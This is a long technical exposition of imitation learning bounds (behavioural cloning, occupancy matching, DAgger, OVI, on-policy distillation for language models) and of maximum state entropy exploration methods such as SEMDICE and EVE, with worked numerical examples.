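Suppose a robot has to walk along a narrow ledge for H steps. It earns 1 point for each correct step and nothing more once it falls. The expert never falls. A cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, and one wrong action is enough to fall. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out the expected loss. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs the remaining H−t+1 points, so

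expected loss = the sum over t from 1 to H of ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H−t+1).

When εH is small, this is close to εH²/2. The table uses ε = 0.001 and compares the ledge with a wide path, where a wrong action loses one point and the robot then continues as before.

| Steps | Points lost on the ledge | Points lost on the wide path |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Doubling the walk on the ledge from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the loss is at most on the order of εH², and gave a three-state example where it is that large. The loss can grow this fast because ε measures mistakes in the states the expert visited, while the score depends on the states the robot visits. For example, a driving policy cloned from an expert has few recordings of how to steer back from the verge, because the expert rarely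 drifted towards it.

Occupancy matching measures the mismatch in the states the learner itself visits. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss over H steps is at most H times half the sum of |d − e|, without a second factor of H. On the 100-step ledge, the cloned policy's error rate is 0.1%, but its occupancy differs from the expert's by 4.9%, and it loses exactly that share of the points. To reduce that difference, though, the learner must find out where its own policy leads, which requires either practice in the environment or a model of the dynamics.

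### How many recordings each approach needs

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't specify how much data is needed to reach it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, cloning performs as well as the expert after a single recording.

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore bound the loss in terms of the number of recordings N and the number of states S. Their policies can use a different rule at every time step. With a deterministic expert, cloning loses at most on the order of SH²/N, and no algorithm has a better worst case. At each step, the agent has a roughly S/N chance of meeting a state missing from the recordings. The chance that it has done so by step t is about St/N, and in the worst environment it never returns to a recorded state. Summing this chance over H steps gives a loss on the order of SH²/N.

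The limit applies to every algorithm that has only recordings, including occupancy-matching methods such as ValueDICE when they run without practice data. It also applies when the learner can practise for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches.

Knowing the full dynamics does help. MIMIC-MD copies the expert in every recorded state. In the remaining states, it chooses actions that bring its visits as close as possible to the recorded ones. Its loss is at most on the order of SH^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no algorithm can improve on the power 3/2 of H once there are at least three states. They explain the gain with the example of a car that has left the road. A driver who knows how the car responds can steer back, so an early mistake doesn't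 have to spoil the rest of the trip.

MIMIC-MD combines copying and matching. A learner that only matches the recorded visits has to estimate how often the expert is in each state at each step. The error in these estimates is of order √(S/N) per step, or H√(S/N) in total. The next table compares the three bounds for 10 states and 100 steps, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Recordings | Cloning, SH²/N | Matching visits, H√(S/N) | Hybrid, SH^(3/2)/N |
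|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Occupancy matching has the better bound when there are few recordings, and behavioral cloning has the better bound when there are many. If the expert is deterministic, one recording of a state shows which action it takes there. How often the expert visits that state also depends on chance events in the environment, so estimating that frequency takes many recordings. A learner that only matches visit frequencies tries to reproduce those chance events too. The hybrid avoids this problem by copying the expert's actions wherever it can.

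GAIL matches recorded visits. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, Xu and colleagues showed in 2020 that GAIL improves the dependence on the horizon from 1/(1−γ)² to 1/(1−γ), or from 10,000 to 100 when γ = 0.99. But with N recordings, its error falls as 1/√N, compared with 1/N for cloning, and the analysis implicitly assumes known dynamics. In practice, GAIL learns about the dynamics by practising, and N doesn't include those practice steps.

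The 2021 paper also considers experts who are optimal for the true reward. Knowing that the expert is optimal can help a great deal when the dynamics are known. In a three-state environment with a reward only at the end, the loss can fall to the order of 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of steps. When the dynamics are unknown, this knowledge doesn't improve the worst case. Learning from a reward instead of an expert takes far more experience. With four actions and the same 10 states and 100 steps, ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of 40 million episodes to get within one point, compared with 100,000 recordings for cloning.

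### Asking the expert for corrections

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, deals with drift in another way. The learner acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains on all the labels collected so far and repeats the process. If it drifts towards the verge, it can learn from the expert's labels how to steer back.

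This is still copying actions, but in the learner's own states. The benefit depends on the recoverability μ, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On the wide path μ is 1. On the ledge it is H, because even the expert can't undo a fall. DAgger's loss is at most the order of

μH log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of episodes and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. This is linear in H on the wide path and quadratic on the ledge.

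DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training. This is awkward for human experts. A driver, for example, has to say how they would steer while the learned policy is steering.

### When cloning closes the gap

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra prove that cloning can do much better than the classical argument suggests. Their version minimises the log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over the recorded steps, which is already standard practice. The guarantee for deterministic experts has these conditions:

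- **Representable expert:** the learner's set of policies Π contains the expert's policy exactly.
- **Bounded total:** the rewards in any run add up to between 0 and R.
- **Independent recordings:** all n recordings come from running the expert in the environment where the learner will act.

With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is then at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.14 whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. The bound can still depend on the horizon H through R or Π. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H. For the bound to stay the same as runs get longer, the set of policies Π must also stay the same size, which usually means applying the same network at every step.

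The proof counts runs with a mistake instead of individual mistakes. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% over 100 steps. The mistakes could be spread out, with one in each of 10% of runs, or concentrated, with mistakes at every step of one run in a thousand. A run can lose at most 100 points, so the spread-out mistakes could lower the average score by 10 points, but the concentrated ones by only 0.1. The classical bound uses only the error rate, so it has to allow for the larger loss.

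Until the learner and the expert first disagree, a run looks the same whichever of them is acting. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same in the expert's runs as in the learner's. The loss is at most R times that chance, and log-loss training on whole recordings makes the chance small. Drifting into unfamiliar states doesn't add to this bound, because the bound already assumes any run with a disagreement loses everything.

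This doesn't contradict the SH²/N limit, because Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate table of actions for each time step. With 10 states and four actions, log|Π| is about 14 for a single table but 1,386 for 100 tables, one per step, which brings back the missing factor of H. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical work shares parameters across steps.

They also prove that no method, even one that queries the expert, can guarantee a better rate than H/n for every set of policies. This holds even with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1. Queries can still help for some sets of policies. For example, when each step has its own separate rule, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with the smaller μ.

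### Where the conditions fail

Experts who randomise are harder to copy because the main part of the loss falls only as 1/√n. If every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed for a fixed loss can grow as H², even when the learner can query the expert. The growth is linear in H if no single action changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount. The loss falls slowly because the learner must estimate the expert's probabilities, and at the fork its estimate of the 70–30 split is typically off by √(0.21/n), or 4.6 percentage points after 100 recordings. Matching visits uses the same recordings and has the same error.

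A larger difficulty is that the learner may be unable to represent the expert. If even the best available policy errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states, ordinary cloning's bound contains a term RHε that more recordings can't shrink. With R = H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this term is 10 points. Foster and colleagues remove the extra H from the bound only under the stricter condition that the best available policy produces nearly the same distribution over whole runs as the expert.

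Their experiments mostly tested cloning under the most favorable conditions. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert exactly, and they scaled rewards so that longer runs didn't earn more in total. On Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, longer runs didn't noticeably increase the loss. On the Atari game BeamRider, the loss fell slightly as runs got longer. These results fit the theory but don't show what happens when the learner's network is smaller than the expert's or has a different architecture.

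The dynamics must also be the same in training and in use. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that unlimited recordings from dry roads may not determine what the expert would do on ice. Their method assumes recordings labelled with the expert's actions in the old environment, and recordings of only the same expert's states in the new one. It runs one policy that fits the labelled recordings and compares it with a small group of others that fit equally well. The agent stops as soon as any of the others would act differently.

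If the expert is deterministic and the total cost is bounded, the chance of stopping unnecessarily and the excess cost before stopping both fall roughly as 1/√n, regardless of the number of steps. Stopping keeps the agent from acting on a guess, but it leaves the task unfinished. A learner that can practise in the new environment might do more, because it can search for a way back to the recorded states.

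### A learner smaller than the expert

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, start from the case where the learner can't represent the expert's policy. An expert may choose between equally good actions by a complicated rule that has no effect on its return. Cloning and DAgger both try to reproduce this rule, but a learner that only has to match the expert's return can ignore it.

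An alternative assumption, called Q-realizability, is that the learner's set of candidate value functions contains the expert's true value function Q(s,a). This function gives the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert makes all later choices. The learner can't measure these values directly because it never observes rewards.

The method relies on an exact formula for the loss. At each time step, take the states the learner reaches and average the difference in Q between the expert's action and the learner's. Adding these averages over all steps gives the expected return that the learner loses. Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), makes this sum small one time step at a time:

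1. Run the policy learned for the earlier steps many times, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached at the current step.
2. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's answers look best compared with the learner's actions.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η × its value), where η is a learning rate, rescale the probabilities, and go back to 2.
4. After K rounds, use the average of the K policies at this time step and move on to the next.

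This is also a game between a policy and an opponent, but the opponent chooses value functions instead of costs. The learner trains in time order. The states it reaches at each step depend only on its earlier choices, so they stay fixed while it trains on them.

To get within ε of the expert's return, OVI needs at most

H⁵ Q_max⁴ log(A) log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

expert queries, up to constants and logarithms. A is the number of actions, 𝒬 is the set of candidate value functions, and Q_max is the largest total reward in a run. The number of possible expert policies doesn't appear. The price is a steep dependence on everything else. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 32, or by 512 if Q_max doubles too. If 𝒬 is convex, the power of 1/ε drops from four to two.

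### Why recordings aren't enough for values

Suppose a player chooses between two doors and then presses one of two buttons. Behind the left door, either button gives a reward of 1. Behind the right door, only one button does, and the expert knows which. Both doors have a value of 1 under the expert, who always goes left. A learner that splits evenly between actions of equal value goes right half the time and presses the wrong button in half of those runs, so it gets 1/4 less reward than the expert on average. More recordings of the expert don't help, because the expert never opens the right door, but asking the expert once which button to press there would be enough to close the gap.

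Viano and colleagues prove that such a loss of at least 1/4 can persist with unlimited recordings, for a broad class of policies built from value functions. In this example, a cloned policy would go left and lose nothing. With many starting states, however, the expert's choice of door could follow an arbitrary pattern, and learning it would take a recording of each state. In their main lower bound, each run has two steps and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of them correct. Even so, any algorithm that uses only recordings needs on the order of X/ε of them to reach accuracy ε, where X is proportional to the number of states. For a million states and an accuracy of 0.1, that is on the order of 10 million recordings.

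Knowing the reward does not replace knowing the values. The paper describes two-step environments where a learner that knows the exact reward function and can query the expert still needs on the order of X/ε rounds, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

### What the small-network experiment measures

In their main experiment, Viano and colleagues trained experts with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on four standard control tasks. The learners had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Cloning and SPOIL, an earlier value-based method that doesn't query the expert, each received 10 expert recordings. DAgger and OVI each had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own runs. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds.

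With 64 neurons per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their scores fell as the networks shrank. OVI had the best results across the range of sizes and still performed well with two neurons per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI. DAgger also queries the expert and SPOIL also uses value functions, so neither feature alone explains OVI's advantage.

The tasks are small, though, and the experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The comparison also included no occupancy-matching method such as GAIL, so it doesn't show whether matching beats cloning. The methods differ in the help they receive as well as in what they try to reproduce.

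| Method | Access to the environment | Queries to the expert | What it tries to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | none | no | actions in recorded states |
| GAIL | practice | no | occupancy |
| MIMIC-MD | known dynamics | no | actions in recorded states, visits elsewhere |
| DAgger | practice | yes | actions in its own states |
| OVI | practice | yes | return |

In a separate synthetic environment, OVI's return approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did. But OVI's runs got no closer to the expert's, while DAgger's steadily did. So OVI's results aren't evidence for occupancy matching. If anything, they show that matching the expert's visits can be unnecessary when only the return matters.

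OVI's guarantee is also narrower. Matching the occupancy ensures that the learner does as well as the expert under every reward on state-action pairs, but OVI ensures this only for rewards whose value functions are in its candidate set. If both rooms in the fork give the same reward, OVI can choose any split between them, however far from the expert's.

### Imitation in language models

Language models generate text in tokens, each a word or part of one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text. The dynamics are deterministic and known, so practice requires only computation.

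Fine-tuning a model on written examples is behavioural cloning with log loss, and the same network chooses every token. Foster and colleagues' theorems therefore apply directly if the model can represent the writer, which may depend on the length of the text. In their bracket task, the model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, and the loss increased with the sequence's length. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

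Knowing the dynamics helps a language model less than it helps a driver. A driver can steer back into the lane, but a model can't delete a token it has already written, so after a mistake it never gets back to a text in the expert's demonstrations. It has to continue sensibly from a text that contains a mistake, and demonstrations without mistakes include no examples of this.

Perfect cloning and perfect matching also give the same result. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that copies all of these also reproduces the expert's distribution over texts. The two objectives give different results only when the model is imperfect. Log-loss cloning minimises the forward divergence, KL(e‖d), over whole texts, where e is the expert's distribution and d is the learner's. To minimise the reverse divergence, KL(d‖e), a learner needs the expert's probability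 for the learner's own text, which a human author can't supply.

A language model can serve as an expert that the learner queries during training. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes its own responses, and a larger teacher model assigns a probability to each token. If the student samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.1, that token adds log 5, or about 1.61, to the estimate of the student's divergence from the teacher. When training minimises KL(d‖e) over whole responses, distillation both queries the expert and matches its occupancy. It needs no discriminator, because the teacher provides the probabilities that a discriminator would have to estimate.

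In distillation, the learner is usually a smaller model than the expert, so it probably can't represent the expert. Viano and colleagues expect queries to help most in this case. They also prove that a variant of OVI works if either of two assumptions about the value functions holds, even when we don't know which. This variant mixes the expert's runs with the learner's, as distillation often does.

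Inverse reinforcement learning is an option when the teacher can't answer questions. One approach treats a complete response as a single action. With 50,000 possible tokens, that means searching among about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. OVI would reduce the search to 100 choices among 50,000 tokens, but it requires a value for every partial response and a teacher to query. Viano and colleagues' experiments don't include language models and don't show whether this reduction would carry over to practical training.

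### When each approach is the better choice

When the learner has only recordings of the expert, occupancy matching has no proven general advantage over cloning. Cloning has the best possible worst-case performance for deterministic experts and is much simpler to train. It is also a strong choice when the learner has the same kind of network as the expert and works under the same conditions, even if the task has many steps.

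Occupancy matching has an advantage when the expert is no longer available, recordings are scarce and the learner can practise easily. The task must also allow recovery from mistakes, since practice can't help a robot that has fallen off a ledge. Even then, in theory it is better to copy the expert in the recorded states and match the expert's visits only in the others.

If the expert can be queried, DAgger or on-policy distillation addresses drift more directly than a discriminator does. A learner much smaller than its expert may do better still by learning values, if its users care only about the return.

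## How agents are trained to cover the state space

An exploring agent's entropy reward is −log d(s), where d(s) is how often the agent visits state s. The agent has to estimate d(s) from its own visits alone, whereas an imitation learner can also compare its visits with an expert's recordings. Counting visits doesn't work when states almost never repeat, so researchers divide the space into cells, fit a density model, or measure the distances between visited states.

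### Counts on a grid

Hazan and colleagues divided the state space of each test task into a grid of cells. Two of the tasks have only two state variables each. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and they divided its positions and velocities into a 10 × 9 grid. For Pendulum, a swinging rod with a motor, they used an 8 × 8 grid. The third task, Ant, uses a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 29 numbers. They kept its x and y position and compressed the other 27 numbers into five random combinations. With 16 bins for each position coordinate and 15 for each combination, the grid still has about 194 million cells.

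The agents minimised KL(uniform‖d), the divergence between a uniform target and their distribution of state visits d, instead of maximising entropy. The gradient of this divergence gives a reward proportional to 1/d(s), so a cell with four times as many visits has a quarter of the reward. Each round added a policy to the Frank–Wolfe mixture. For Ant, the updated mixture then ran for ten trials of 10,000 steps to provide new visit counts.

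In all three tasks, entropy rose as the mixture grew. On Ant, larger mixtures reached more distinct x–y cells in the same number of steps, averaged over 20 executions.

The only comparison was with an agent that acted at random, which is a weak baseline. After 10,000 random steps left or right along a line, a walker is typically about 100 steps from where it began, because most of its moves cancel out. An agent that always went right would get 100 times as far without measuring coverage. In MountainCar, random pushes also fail to build up the momentum the car needs. The experiments, which Hazan and colleagues describe as preliminary, therefore show that the cycle of counting, planning and mixing works with neural networks, but not that it beats count bonuses or random network distillation.

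Gr​id-based entropy estimates stop working in Ant, where the 100,000 recorded steps could reach at most 0.05% of the cells. If every step lands in a new cell, the estimated entropy is log 100,000, or about 11.5, however close together those cells are. *SUN* (2026) reports this problem in its own tests, where each occupied cell held roughly one sample, so the grid's entropy was no more informative than the number of occupied cells.

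### Learned density models

A density model replaces the grid with a function q(s), trained to be high where the agent has often been. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) lets the designer choose a target distribution p*(s) and trains the agent to match it. Minimising KL(d‖p*) leads to the reward

log p*(s) − log q(s).

When the target distribution is uniform, this reduces to the entropy reward. The paper argues that earlier exploration methods almost match a distribution but omit the entropy term.

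The fork shows why that term matters. Suppose the target for START, A and B is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). If the reward is log p* alone, the agent gets −0.51 in A and −1.20 in B, so it never goes to B. With both terms, an agent that goes to A 80% of the time gets −0.18 there and 0.51 in B, which pushes it back towards B. The two rewards are equal when the agent goes to A two-thirds of the time, which matches the target. This is occupancy matching with a hand-written target instead of an expert's.

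A poor density model can reward familiar states more than new ones. If half of an agent's visits are at position −1 and half at position 1, a single bell curve fitted to them peaks at 0, where the agent has never been. The reward −log q is then 0.92 at 0 and 1.42 at the two familiar positions. A more flexible model would avoid this mistake, but it requires fitting more parameters to the same visits and must still be updated as the policy changes.

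### Distances to nearest neighbours

Another approach estimates the density from distances alone. Take n visited states, each described by m numbers. Around one of them, draw a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour, at distance ρ. The ball's volume is cρᵐ, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, π in a plane). It holds about k of the n visits, so the density there is roughly

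k / (n c ρᵐ).

Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log density ≈ log(nc/k) + m log ρ.

Only ρ varies between states. The constant and the factor m don't affect which policy is best in an endless task, so the reward can be just log ρ.

Averaging over all the visits gives an estimate of the entropy. *SUN* uses a refined version that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987:

entropy ≈ ψ(n) − ψ(k) + log c + (m/n) × the sum over visits of log ρ.

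The digamma function ψ is close to a logarithm and corrects a bias that matters when k is small. According to *K-Myriad* (2026), the nearest-neighbour estimate converges to the true entropy as the number of samples grows.

Suppose an agent on a line has visited positions 0, 1, 3 and 10, and k is 1.

| Position | Distance to nearest neighbour | Estimated density | Reward, log ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
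| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.018 | 1.95 |

The estimated entropy is 1.83 + 0.69 + 0.66 = 3.19 nats. If the agent had visited 6 instead of 1, the distances would be 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the estimate would rise to 3.70. The entropy estimated from a grid with cells one unit wide is log 4 in both cases. *SUN* gives a more extreme example, in which two sets of samples occupy the same nine cells but their nearest-neighbour entropies differ by more than 3 nats.

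When two visits coincide, ρ is zero and log ρ is minus infinity. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, log(ρ + 1), that avoids this.

### Whose visits to measure

The designer chooses which state visits to measure distances between. In 2021, Mutti, Lorenzo Pratissoli and Marcello Restelli used the estimator to improve a policy directly, correcting for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one being updated. The same year, Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel used distances between states in a replay buffer.

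Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, point out that the buffer's entropy is not the same as the policy's entropy. In the fork, an agent that switches between "always A" and "always B" during training fills its buffer evenly, although neither policy covers both rooms. Importance weights can correct for this, but each weight is the product of the probability ratios of all the actions in a run, so the correction quickly becomes unreliable as runs get longer. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each action in a 100-step run, the weight of that run is about 13,800.

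Single-run coverage depends on all the visits in the current run, both past and future. In *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) add a record of the agent's past visits to a prediction of its future ones. The agent then picks the action whose total has the highest entropy. In the earlier two-room example, an agent that has visited the middle, the left room and the middle again has a record of (1/2, 1/4, 0) for the middle, left and right. Going right would add (0, 0, 1/4) and going left would add (0, 1/4, 0), so the agent goes right.

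A recurrent network learns the predictions from experience, one step at a time. The method needs neither a density model nor nearest neighbours, but its basic version keeps a separate entry for every state.

### SEMDICE: one policy from stored data

Lee, Sun and Abbeel's method, SEMDICE, searches over occupancies for a single memoryless policy with high state entropy, using data from any earlier policies. Write b for the occupancy of the stored data. The method maximises

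state entropy of d − α × the sum over (s,a) of b(s,a) f( d(s,a)/b(s,a) ),

subject to the Bellman flow constraints. The function f is convex and zero at 1, so the second term penalises occupancies far from the data, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Solving this directly would require the environment's transition probabilities. Lee and colleagues therefore attach a multiplier ν(s) to each flow constraint. A second multiplier, μ(s), links the table of state-action pairs to the table of states. The problem then becomes to minimise, over ν and μ,

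(1−γ) × the average of ν at the start + the average over the data of α f*(e(s,a)/α) + the sum over s of exp(−μ(s) − 1),

where

e(s,a) = μ(s) + γ × the expected value of ν at the next state − ν(s),

and f* is the Fenchel conjugate of f, restricted to non-negative occupancies. This is a single convex minimisation, with no opposing player.

At the solution, the multiplier μ(s) equals −log d(s) − 1, which is the gradient of entropy, so μ is the reward and the multiplier ν is its value function. Frank–Wolfe recomputes that reward in every round, whereas SEMDICE solves for the reward and the occupancy together. The value of e then determines the ratio between how often the new policy should visit each state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. With the f used in the paper, e/α values of −1, 0 and 1 give ratios of 0.37, 1 and 2.

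The penalty can keep the policy close to the stored data. If 90% of the fork's stored runs go to A, the resulting policy still goes to A 74% of the time with α = 0.5, and 55% with α = 0.05. As the agent adds its own runs to the buffer, the data become more even and this effect weakens. A very small α would reduce the effect from the start, but Lee and colleagues found that it can make training numerically unstable.

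With neural networks, training repeats these steps:

1. Take an action and store the result.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps and make one gradient update to μ and ν.
3. Update a network that predicts e for any action.
4. Update the policy towards actions with a high e.

The network version introduces error in two ways. It uses the single next state recorded in the data instead of the expected value, which is exact only in a deterministic environment, and it estimates the density of the stored data from nearest neighbours. Lee and colleagues argue that with a perfect density estimate their method would have the right target, whereas the earlier replay methods would still maximise the buffer's entropy.

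### How SEMDICE performed

The cleanest test used random environments with 20 states and 4 actions, repeated 100 times. Each method collected 1,000 episodes, ten at a time. Only SEMDICE learned a policy that reached the maximum state entropy. A baseline that used −log(the state's share of stored visits) as its reward collected data spread almost as evenly across states as possible, but its policy visited states less evenly. Lee and colleagues report, without showing the results, that an ordinary policy gradient using fresh data could get close to the maximum with a carefully chosen learning rate and 100 times as many samples.

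Researchers compared SEMDICE with three earlier entropy methods on MountainCar. They collected 30,000 states from each policy after 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 training steps and counted visits on a 51 × 51 grid. The earlier methods' coverage kept shifting, while SEMDICE's grew and then settled.

The largest test covered a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with two million steps of training. SEMDICE had the highest entropy by the nearest-neighbour estimate on the walker and the arm, and was close to the highest on the four-legged robot. On the walker, several other methods reached a similar level only after nearly two million steps, while SEMDICE had a good policy after about 100,000. The comparison may favour SEMDICE somewhat, because the other methods kept settings from a benchmark that used much larger networks.

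### EVE: the steady state without test runs

SEMDICE still uses discounted visits. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) argues that an exploring agent should also reach states beyond the discount horizon. Its method, EVE (eigenvector-based exploration), maximises the entropy of the long-run share of time spent in each state-action pair. EVE avoids rollouts, the repeated test runs that other methods use to estimate visits.

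Maximizing entropy over state-action pairs can produce different behavior from maximizing entropy over states. Suppose an agent in room X can stay or go to room Y, and in Y it can only go back. Entropy over pairs is highest when the agent spends equal time on "stay", "go" and "back", which puts it in X two-thirds of the time. To maximize entropy over states, it would have to split its time evenly between the rooms by leaving X at every opportunity.

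EVE uses the reward −log d(s,a) and subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. Argenis Arriojas and others had earlier found the best policy for a fixed reward from a matrix that combines the environment's transitions, π₀ and the reward. The matrix has two leading eigenvectors, u and v. The best policy chooses actions in proportion to π₀(a|s)u(s,a), and its occupancy is u(s,a)v(s,a).

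Here the reward depends on that same occupancy. Adamczyk and colleagues substitute −log(uv) for the reward and eliminate v. In the simplest case, this leaves the update

u(s,a) ← √( F(s,a) / B(s,a) ).

F is the average of u over the pairs that can follow (s,a) under π₀. B is the sum of 1/u over the pairs that can precede (s,a), each weighted by the probability that it leads to (s,a). When u stops changing, the resulting policy replaces π₀ and the process starts again. The penalty disappears once the policy matches π₀.

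In the two-room example, suppose the reference policy leaves X 10% of the time and every u starts at 1. For "stay", F is 1 and B is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so u becomes 0.75. For "go", B is 0.2, so u becomes 2.24. This raises the probability of leaving from 10% to 25%, and further updates bring it to 31%. Using each new policy as the next reference gives 42%, then 47%, and eventually 50%, where the agent spends equal time on all three pairs.

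Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the inner updates converge in deterministic environments where the agent can reach any state-action pair from any other and isn't locked into a fixed cycle. Changing the reference never lowers the entropy.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE on one small grid with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. Over five initialisations, EVE's entropy came close to the maximum possible, log(number of pairs). EVE reached a higher entropy in fewer iterations than the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues and several methods that recompute the reward from rollouts. Those methods oscillated until Adamczyk and colleagues blended each new reward with the old one.

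EVE received the full transition matrix, though, so it saves the computation of simulating a known environment but doesn't discover an unknown one. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest learning the transitions during training. The agent would then have to explore to collect data, and it would need to model both where each action leads and which state-action pairs lead to each state. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics, although they cite an extension to random ones.

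### Faster rates for a different entropy

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) reduced the 1/ε⁶ in Hazan and colleagues' bound to 1/ε² for small, unknown environments. It uses a different game, in which a forecaster predicts which state-action pairs the agent will visit, and the agent receives a reward of log(1/predicted probability) for each visit.

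The forecaster adds 1 to every count. If A and B are the only options, and A has been visited ten times and B never, it predicts probabilities of 11/12 and 1/12, so the rewards are 0.09 and 2.48. An unvisited option therefore has a finite reward without a separate smoothing constant. The forecaster needs only the running average of all visits, so one run from each new policy is enough.

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The first row is Tiapkin and colleagues' conversion of the earlier result to the episodic setting.

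| Algorithm | Episodes needed for accuracy ε |
|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| EntGame | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε |

RegEntGame is EntGame with an entropy bonus for the agent's actions. The first term of its bound is much smaller than EntGame's, but the second is very large, so with 10 states and 100 steps, the bound is lower than EntGame's only when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁰.

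The objective also changed. Hazan and colleagues average the visits over time and then compute the entropy, while Tiapkin and colleagues compute the entropy at each step and add up the results. For example, an agent that walks round a ring of four rooms, always starting in the same one, visits each room equally often, so its average visits have an entropy of 1.386. But its position at each step is certain, so the step entropies sum to zero, the lowest possible value under the new objective.

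Tiapkin and colleagues prefer the summed version when the environment's rules change from step to step. They conjecture that EntGame would be similarly fast on the original objective. They used that objective in their experiment, where the rules don't change.

Maximising the entropy of the entire run has a still faster rate, 1/ε. This objective is easier partly because it requires less coverage. In a deterministic environment, choosing actions uniformly at random maximises it. In a test on a chain of 31 states where the agent moves the wrong way 10% of the time, the best policy for whole-run entropy was nearly the same as acting at random, while the best policy for the entropy of state visits covered the states more evenly.

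### What counts as a state

Every estimator above measures the entropy of whatever description of the state the designer supplies. Suppose the true state is a position x, and the designer instead uses a feature y = g(x), where g only increases. Then

entropy of y = entropy of x + the average of log g′(x) over the visits.

The last term is the ordinary return for a fixed reward, log g′(x). So stretching part of the state space has the same effect as rewarding the agent for going there. If x runs from 0 to 1 and y = x², an agent that covers y evenly spends 75% of its time in the upper half of x.

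Changing units, for example from metres to centimetres, only adds a constant to the exact entropy, but it can change nearest-neighbour rewards because it affects which states are close together. For a robot that can walk 5 metres or turn a joint by 90 degrees, measuring angles in degrees gives distances of 5 and 90, so turning the joint looks far more novel. In radians, the distances are 5 and 1.57, so walking looks more novel.

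Leaving features out has a larger effect. Hazan and colleagues gave Ant's position two of the seven dimensions and compressed everything else into the other five. This favours an ant that travels, whereas a description of only joint angles would favour one that moves its legs on the spot.

Raw pixels are usually a bad choice for measuring the distance between images. In 84 × 84 greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1, moving a white 4 × 4 square to a new place on a black background changes 32 pixels, a distance of 5.7. Two images of random static are about 34 apart, so an agent rewarded for distance gets more reward from watching static than from moving the square. Adamczyk and colleagues likewise say that their method doesn't suit noisy-television problems.

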